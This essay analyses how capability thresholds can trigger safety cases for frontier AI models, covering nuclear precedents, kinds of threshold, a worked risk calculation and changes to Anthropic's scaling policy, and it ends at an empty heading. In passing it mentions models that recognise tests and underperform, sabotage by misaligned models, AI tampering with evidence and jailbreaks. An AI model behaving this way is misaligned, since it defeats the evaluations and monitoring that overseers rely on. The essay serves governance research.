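# Capability thresholds as triggers for frontier AI safety cases

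## What safety cases and thresholds are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and the companies that build them must repeatedly decide whether the newest one is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Since 2023, some of these companies have promised, and some legislators have proposed, to tie that decision to a threshold set in advance. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer must write a safety case, which is an argument for why going ahead is acceptable. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, while the thresholds come mostly from the AI companies' own policies.

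### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four parts. The claim defines "safe" for this system in terms of an outcome, such as the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event, rather than the developer's effort. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and expert judgements. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. The context sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, namely who has access, with which safeguards and for how long. British nuclear inspectors look for the same trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

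Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch such a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. They claim that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. They argue that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a set of red lines, each marking a dangerous ability. As evidence they list the evaluation results with the scripts that produced them, the record of how experts chose the red lines, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case also allows for a year of progress in prompting the model and connecting it to tools, and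 for some further training. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice for a real model.

Whether test results support the claim depends on the context. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone could download it and train it further. The test results would be the same, but they would no longer support the claim, because nobody could keep the model within the allowance. A safety case also presumes that the system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is not, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

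Safety cases developed in British industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in nuclear power. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required every plant to have a licence. According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Chemical manufacturers had to write similar safety reports from 1984, after disasters at Flixborough in England, where 28 people died, and at Seveso in Italy. The offshore oil industry was still exempt when the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and the regulator then required them for Britain's oil and gas platforms.

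Older safety law often prescribed particular guards or inspections. Under a safety case approach, regulators set the goal and the operator has to show how it has met it. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traced this shift in a review of six British industries. The flexibility is much of the appeal for AI, where a detailed rule may be out of date within a year. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, thought most of the benefit came from preparing the case. One operator, anticipating the offshore rules, moved its crew's quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. But evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is scarce, as Buhl and colleagues concede, and a written case can be wrong. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how the manufacturers who wrote the case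 for the RAF's Nimrod declared the aircraft safe and missed the fire hazard that killed all 14 people aboard one in 2006.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In engineering, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator scraps the system. AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and to rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers made throughout development, and that test flights are only one step in showing this. The objection applies to any duty that begins when a trained model crosses a threshold, since by then the developer has already chosen the training data and method.

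AI developers already write other documents that can be mistaken for safety cases. A test report records how the model scored and under what conditions, but the reader has to judge whether the score is good enough. A model card (or system card) presents such results publicly, along with basic facts about the model's training and known limitations. A reviewer can use a checklist of required safeguards to verify that the developer took the listed steps, but not that those steps were enough. Buhl and colleagues likewise argue that a developer that has shown it followed its own safety policy still has to explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, and in particular why a model below the policy's thresholds is safe to release.

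### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a level at which a duty begins to apply. Companies and legislators define thresholds by company size, training compute, capability or risk. These measures differ mainly in how closely they relate to the harm people are worried about.

Company size is the trigger least directly tied to a model's capabilities. It is usually measured by annual revenue, which anyone with the company's accounts can check. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires only "large" frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Size is a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor guide to what any one of its models can do, since a small firm may build a dangerous one.

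A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^25 or 10^26. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Compute is linked to harm only statistically, because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats compute as at best a first filter in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. The filter may also be becoming less precise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it compute for longer before it answers.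 A count of training operations captures these gains only in part.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do, that would make serious harm more likely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes many examples. One, from the coding company Magic, is a model that would enable a malicious non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent. Such thresholds are tied much more closely to harm than a count of operations is, but they are harder to apply because most are written in words, and someone has to decide when help becomes "significant" or "meaningful". Magic and xAI rely more on scores in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Scores give a sharper threshold, but it is less clear what a given score means for a would-be attacker. Even when a capability is measured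 well, harm also depends on who can access the model, what safeguards it has, and what people actually do with it after release.

In principle, risk thresholds take all of those things into account. They limit the estimated harm itself, normally by combining a probability with a severity, like the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of flights and know how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier AI, and Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. The Forum speaks for companies that already use capability thresholds, but its reasoning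 holds up, because a threshold cannot trigger anything if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. Meta has tried an intermediate form, which starts from a catastrophic outcome and depends on whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

### Evaluations, elicitation and if-then commitments

Developers test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold using dangerous-capability evaluations, which check for particularly harmful knowledge or skills, such as being able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much access to the model helped novices, measuring how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring its answers on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Each test gives only partial evidence, and people at the company still have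 to judge whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when asked once, in plain words and with no tools, may manage it with a better prompt, a web browser or some extra training on similar tasks. Careless elicitation therefore makes a model look weaker than it is. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

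An if-then commitment is a developer's advance promise to take a specified step if a model reaches a specified capability. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer strengthens security, limits deployment and adds real-time monitoring. Under the duty studied here, the required response includes an argument. If a model crosses threshold T, its developer must argue claim C before doing act A.

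T might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, C the claim that safeguards keep that help from people who would use it, and A the public release of the model. Other versions apply the requirement earlier, before further training or use inside the company. Once a model crosses T, its developer can no longer use the easiest argument for C, that the model is incapable of the harm, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch. The developer must instead show either that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this to need significant new research, because nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for such systems.

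### How common the pattern is

Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a frontier safety policy, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's latest comparison. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions under which the company will hold back a release. The eight policies with both are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI have thresholds but no such commitment, so their tests could in principle miss that a model has reached a threshold.

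T and A are ordinary features of company policy, but C is harder to count. METR's comparison has no entry for safety cases. Bengio and colleagues write that the frameworks commonly require a first capability evaluation and then, once safeguards are in place, "a residual risk analysis or a safety case". These two can differ considerably, since a residual risk analysis can be a short estimate with no explicit argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues note only that certain frameworks refer to safety cases by name; Feakins and colleagues identify two, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. There are few outside assessments of compliance, so how faithfully the companies follow their frameworks is mostly unknown.

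The counts also go out of date quickly. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2026, METR's index of such policies, *Published company policies*, listed version 3.1.

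## How a threshold and a safety argument divide the work

Sorting models by a capability threshold has to be quick and repeatable, so that two people who test the same model get the same result. Judging a safety case is slow, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Using the threshold as a trigger lets developers and reviewers do the slow work only for models that need it, but it also means that nobody writes or reads a safety case for a dangerous model wrongly placed below the threshold.

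### The parts of the duty

Threshold designs can differ in what they measure, who measures it and when. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal about who should have access to powerful models, presents this threshold alongside the capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers across the industry use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The developer usually takes the measurement, so the company that would bear the duty also produces the result that triggers it. The timing varies too, because a capability test requires a model. METR compared early company policies, which scheduled tests during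 training, before deployment and after it.

The developer also needs to know what to argue and how convincing the argument must be. Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case at one of its thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels". The policy did not say what level was acceptable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November proposal would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate, which at the first threshold would mean showing that they can reliably monitor what the model does.

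The numerical standards that researchers have suggested vary enormously. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a probability below 0.1% that the systems cause a catastrophe while they are deployed, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If the deployment lasted a year, this would be 10,000 times looser than the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch, for a disaster of roughly the same size. Both figures are only illustrations, but a safety case that passed easily under one could fail badly under the other. Regulators in older industries often use two limits. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in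 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, an operator typically has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Who reviews the argument matters as much as the standard. For companies that regulate themselves, Buhl and colleagues recommend that one team writes the safety case, a separate internal team reviews it and the leadership decides. In nuclear power, an outside regulator has to approve the safety case before the operator gets a licence. Clymer and colleagues also propose that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, as well as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

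OpenAI has nevertheless adopted something similar. On 28 September 2026, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Bu Shuqing describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. All of these people work for OpenAI, although auditors are meant to have enough access to check the claims.

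Those guidelines put the gate at the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. A policy that gates only release would not cover training or internal use, when employees give the model access to their own systems.

Designs differ most over what happens when the argument fails. A nuclear operator without an accepted argument gets no licence. Buhl and colleagues also mention a softer arrangement, in which a regulator reads the safety case only after something has gone wrong, to decide whether the developer was negligent. OpenAI's guidelines include a plan for pausing all affected training if a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines the case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)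 points out that OpenAI's November proposal for the industry leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Company policies are often vague about such consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision.

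### What changes when a model crosses the line

Some thresholds trigger a list of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies define thresholds in pairs, so that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. The company does the reasoning when it sets the pair, before any particular model arrives. After that, a reviewer only has to check two measurements. Engineers do something similar with safety integrity levels, which Feakins and colleagues compare with the levels in AI companies' policies. A risk assessment determines the level a component needs, and that level determines how much its designers must reduce the risk. Carmakers can take their levels from an international standard, whereas each AI company has written its own.

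Other thresholds require the developer to choose its own safeguards and write a safety case arguing that they are enough. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI better than fixed rules do, because experts have little confidence in which measures work and the companies know more than the regulators. They also expect the costs to fall on a handful of wealthy companies. The drawbacks are that compliance depends on a reviewer's judgement and that outsiders may never see the whole document. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could write specific rules for risks that experts understand well enough and keep safety cases for the newest systems.

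Clymer and colleagues likewise favour turning safety cases into hard standards where possible. Feakins and colleagues object that this gives up the flexibility that was the reason for using safety cases. They are right about any rule that replaces the safety argument for new models, but the objection is weaker against Buhl and colleagues' version, in which the rules cover models at a capability level that developers have already learned to handle.

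A threshold can also shift the burden of proof. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees has to argue for an exception. The presumption doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model, but if the evidence is unclear, the model stays under the heavier rules. Conversely, a regime can require a safety case without shifting the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe one in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to penalise or restrict them, so a developer can go ahead even if the regulator finds its argument unconvincing.

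Suppose tests show a model gives novices some help with making a pathogen, and nobody can tell whether the company's filters would stop a determined user. If crossing the threshold triggers a list of safeguards, the company installs the listed filters and releases the model. If it triggers only a duty to argue that the model is safe, the company writes down why it believes the filters are adequate, admits the doubt and releases the model. If the company also bears the burden of proof, it has to hold the model back until it has better evidence. Safety cases in nuclear power combine the argument with the burden of proof, and much of their force comes from the burden.

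### The case for using both

Koessler and colleagues use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Training compute is a first filter, and a capability threshold determines which models need more safeguards before a major step. An explicit limit on risk mainly helps companies decide where to set the capability thresholds. This becomes a threshold-triggered safety case if the developer of a model above the capability threshold must also argue that its safeguards are enough. The argument for this hybrid over requiring a safety case for every model has four premises: safety cases take a lot of work and reviewers are scarce; most models are harmless; danger correlates with something developers can measure; and measuring it takes less work than making a safety case.

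Buhl and colleagues divide the developer's expenses into managing the risk properly and documenting it, and they doubt that either is prohibitive. A company that already manages its risks well has met most of the first expense, and templates can reduce the second. For a model that is plainly too weak to do harm, the safety case might be little more than a tidier version of the system card, which they think already contains an implicit safety argument. Expense therefore seems an odd reason to exempt any developer, given what these companies spend on training.

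The shortage of reviewers is harder to answer. Someone who understands the system has to assess each safety case, and Buhl and colleagues list building that capacity among the problems that developers and regulators have yet to solve. If too few reviewers have too many documents to read, they will start to approve them by habit. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", meaning safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. The first premise therefore holds for reviewers' time but not for developers' money.

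In 2024 it was easy to accept that most models were harmless, at least in the sense that they couldn't cause the kind of disaster these policies address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both expected the argument that a model is safe because it can't cause such harm to stop working as systems improved. This may already have happened at the frontier. OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety case for any frontier reinforcement learning run, without first testing capabilities to decide which runs need one, so the company apparently no longer thinks sorting runs this way is worthwhile.

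But most AI models come from well behind the frontier, and for them the premise still looks right. METR's template for their developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, starts with preliminary evaluations that take little effort and a threshold of general capability, and leaves thresholds for specific hazards to a later stage. A hybrid can therefore spare many smaller models from review even if every new frontier model exceeds the threshold.

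Whether danger tracks anything measurable is also disputed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Perplexity is probably a less direct indicator of harm than a capability test, since it measures how well a model predicts text in general. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

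The hybrid can still work with a rough measure because the trigger only has to fire for nearly all the dangerous models, not estimate how dangerous they are, and it may fire for some harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could set the threshold. The company decides how much risk is tolerable, maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It sets the threshold there, or somewhat lower to leave a safety margin. Few companies have done the groundwork. All twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and placing a threshold carefully doesn't help with those.

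The last premise, that measuring takes less work than arguing, is clearly true of compute, which a developer only has to count. It is much less clear for capabilities. To show that a model can't cause a disaster, Clymer and colleagues would have a red team work out how users or the model might cause one, and design test tasks that anyone following those plans would have to complete. The model then has to fail the tasks even after training on them. The developer also has to argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that later changes won't add it, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. This already amounts to a safety case, so a company that does it properly for every model below the threshold saves very little work.

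A threshold saves work for models far below it, but not for models just below it. If a model can't do simple tasks that any attack would require, a simple test is enough, and only models close to the threshold need a full evaluation. The safety argument is also harder to make above the threshold than below it. Control, the next type of argument Clymer and colleagues describe, has to show that users and systems can't get around the developer's safeguards, and it repeats the same red-team exercise with those safeguards in place.

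### An illustrative calculation

Using a trigger can let more dangerous models through than requiring a safety case for every model. Suppose, for illustration, that companies produce 20 models a year and 2 are dangerous. The trigger misses a share m of the dangerous models, and reviewers wrongly accept a share e of the bad arguments they receive. If every model needs a safety case, the expected number of dangerous models that get through is 2e a year. With a trigger, a dangerous model gets through if the trigger misses it, or if the trigger catches it but reviewers accept a bad argument, so the expected number is 2(m + (1 − m)e). If m and e are both 0.1, that is 0.38 a year with the trigger and 0.2 without it.

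The trigger nearly doubles the failures but removes most of the work of writing safety cases. If it also flags 20% of the 18 harmless models, developers write 3.6 cases for harmless models and 1.8 for dangerous ones, a total of 5.4 instead of 20. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Design | Share missed (m) | Bad arguments accepted (e) | Harmless models flagged | Safety cases a year | Dangerous models let through a year |
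|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model needs a case | none | 0.1 | all | 20 | 0.20 |
| Trigger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 5.4 | 0.38 |
| Trigger at a lower level | 0.05 | 0.1 | 40% | 9.1 | 0.29 |
| Trigger with better reviewers | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20% | 5.4 | 0.29 |
| Every model needs a case, reviewers overstretched | none | 0.2 | all | 20 | 0.40 |

Halving the number of dangerous models the trigger misses helps exactly as much as halving the reviewers' mistakes, but lowering the trigger requires more safety cases, while improving review requires more or better reviewers. Even with perfect reviewers, 0.2 dangerous models a year would get through, because reviewers never see the models that the trigger misses.

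The last row shows what happens if spreading the same reviewers over 20 cases doubles the share of bad arguments they accept. Universal review then does slightly worse than the trigger. With these figures, it does worse when e is above 0.19. A supporter of the hybrid therefore has to believe that concentrating the reviewers' attention improves their judgement considerably, or else accept more failures in exchange for less paperwork. The improvement could be large, since a reviewer with 5.4 cases a year has nearly four times as long for each as one with 20. But it could be small if the main difficulty is that nobody yet knows what a good safety case for a capable model looks like.

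The calculation treats danger as a yes-or-no property, so a model that might kill a thousand people counts the same as one that might kill a million. It ignores what is lost when a harmless model is held back because its safety case was poor. It also assumes that writing a safety case has no effect on the model, but a developer may find and fix a problem while writing one, which would favour requiring more cases. Finally, it doesn't account for developers adjusting their models or tests to stay below the threshold, which would raise m.

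The number of dangerous models is also fixed at 2 in 20. If it rose to 10 in 20, the same trigger would require 11 safety cases, saving less than half of the work. It would also let through 1.9 dangerous models a year, compared with 1.0 if every model needed a case. A trigger that made sense when dangerous models were rare could therefore stop being worthwhile within a few years, even if unchanged.

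The two stages may also make mistakes for the same reason. The formula assumes that reviewers would catch 90% of the dangerous models that the trigger missed, if they saw them. But if the testers failed to bring out a model's abilities, or the model recognised the tests and underperformed, the developer would write its safety case from the same misleading results, and the reviewers would probably accept it. If they accepted the case for every model the trigger missed, requiring a case for all 20 models would let through 0.38 dangerous models a year, as many as the trigger does, and the 14.6 extra cases would add no safety. Universal review adds most when the reviewers have evidence that the trigger ignores. For example, a compute threshold would miss a small model with dangerous abilities, but a reviewer who read its test results might catch it.

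## Developer policies that ask for an argument when a threshold is crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for some kind of written safety argument when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's requirement was the most demanding until February 2026, when the company withdrew most of it. Its policy is the easiest to follow over time because each new version comes with a list of changes.

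### Anthropic's reports under versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy at first specified in advance the tests that would show whether a model was dangerous. From version 2.0, in October 2024, staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It credits safety case methods as an inspiration.

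The procedure reached its final form in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested thoroughly. A model met this test if its "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as more training operations, had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Either condition led to full testing and a Capability Report. In the report, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm and show that the model, even without its safety training, lacked the skills for them. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not make this argument, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

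A model above a threshold also needed a Safeguards Report. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it triggered a security standard and a deployment standard from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had to argue in the report that it met both. For deployment, it had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently, and that staff would find and fix successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) quickly enough to prevent serious harm.

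The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approved both reports. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, but needed neither's consent. Without an approved Safeguards Report or equally strong interim measures, Anthropic could not release the model. It also could not train another equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

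### The affirmative case

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a full safety case, an affirmative case about misalignment, applied to models that could do AI research. Version 2.1 of the company's policy, in March 2025, split the existing threshold for such models in two. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. It crossed the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case covering the evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, the monitoring and other safeguards around it, and the reasoning that tied these together. The company expected to need one at the higher threshold too.

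The affirmative case would have been harder to write than a Safeguards Report. For weapons, Anthropic had set the standard beforehand and staff argued that they had met it. For misalignment it had no such standard, so the writers would have had to decide which risks mattered and what level of risk was acceptable before they could argue that the company had reached it. The policy gave the document no review process of its own. It was listed among the required safeguards, which suggests that the same two people would have approved it. (Confusingly, Anthropic also called the arguments inside its two reports affirmative cases.)

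Apparently no model ever triggered the duty. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the scheme.

### Version 3.0 makes the argument a recommendation

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The safety argument is now one of the recommendations for every developer, who at all four thresholds "should make a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

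Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help to novices and one for help to expert teams. The third covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument required at this third threshold is the closest successor to the affirmative case, since it is also about misaligned models. It would be due earlier, as soon as sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic acknowledges that the first such arguments may be simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do.

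The fourth threshold, for automated research, merges two earlier ones, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Under version 3.0, a model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That is much closer to AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4, so a model that can replace an entry-level researcher no longer crosses a threshold on that ground alone. The recommended argument has to cover theft by the strongest states and misuse by the company's own staff, including its chief executive, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with much of the evidence.

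Anthropic's own promises are more modest. According to GovAI, at the sabotage threshold Anthropic will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the automated research threshold it will pursue goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the targets as ambitious but achievable and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but also that they are not hard commitments.

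### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it.

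Anthropic also found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to judge.

The collective action problem is a much stronger reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause than to drop the duty to write an argument, because writing an argument slows a company down far less than stopping does. Anthropic could have kept the affirmative case and published it without letting it block anything. It did keep something similar in its regular Risk Reports, which must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), defends numbered claims about misalignment,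 including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The main difference is that a weak argument would have counted under version 2.2 as a failure to put a required safeguard in place, whereas Anthropic can now acknowledge the weakness and go ahead.

Opinions differ on how much was lost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the day of the release, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments, though people had taken it for a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replies that people made important decisions relying on that promise. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic judges the arguments and can change the text at any time. He adds that if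 the recommendations are what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

This last objection is strongest at the automated research threshold. For novice weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the recommended standard, though it can't guarantee this. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry. So the commitment is weakest at the threshold where Anthropic thinks the other dangers could all develop very quickly.

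### What can still stop Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It makes development and deployment conditional on a threshold-triggered argument, but only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

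A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and again delay until it does. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not, which may be the most likely situation, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

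The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the approval decision. The board and the trust must also agree if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In one respect this is stricter than version 2.2, which required only their attention.

### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic changed the automated research threshold twice within five months of introducing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for expert weapons teams. It made the threshold harder to cross by requiring a model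 to substitute for scarce specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds, rather than significantly help such teams. It also made the threshold easier to cross by lowering the required severity of the weapons from far worse than COVID-19, in the February text, to comparable to it.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the automated research threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must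 seem likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met because the overall pace would not have risen. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

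### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

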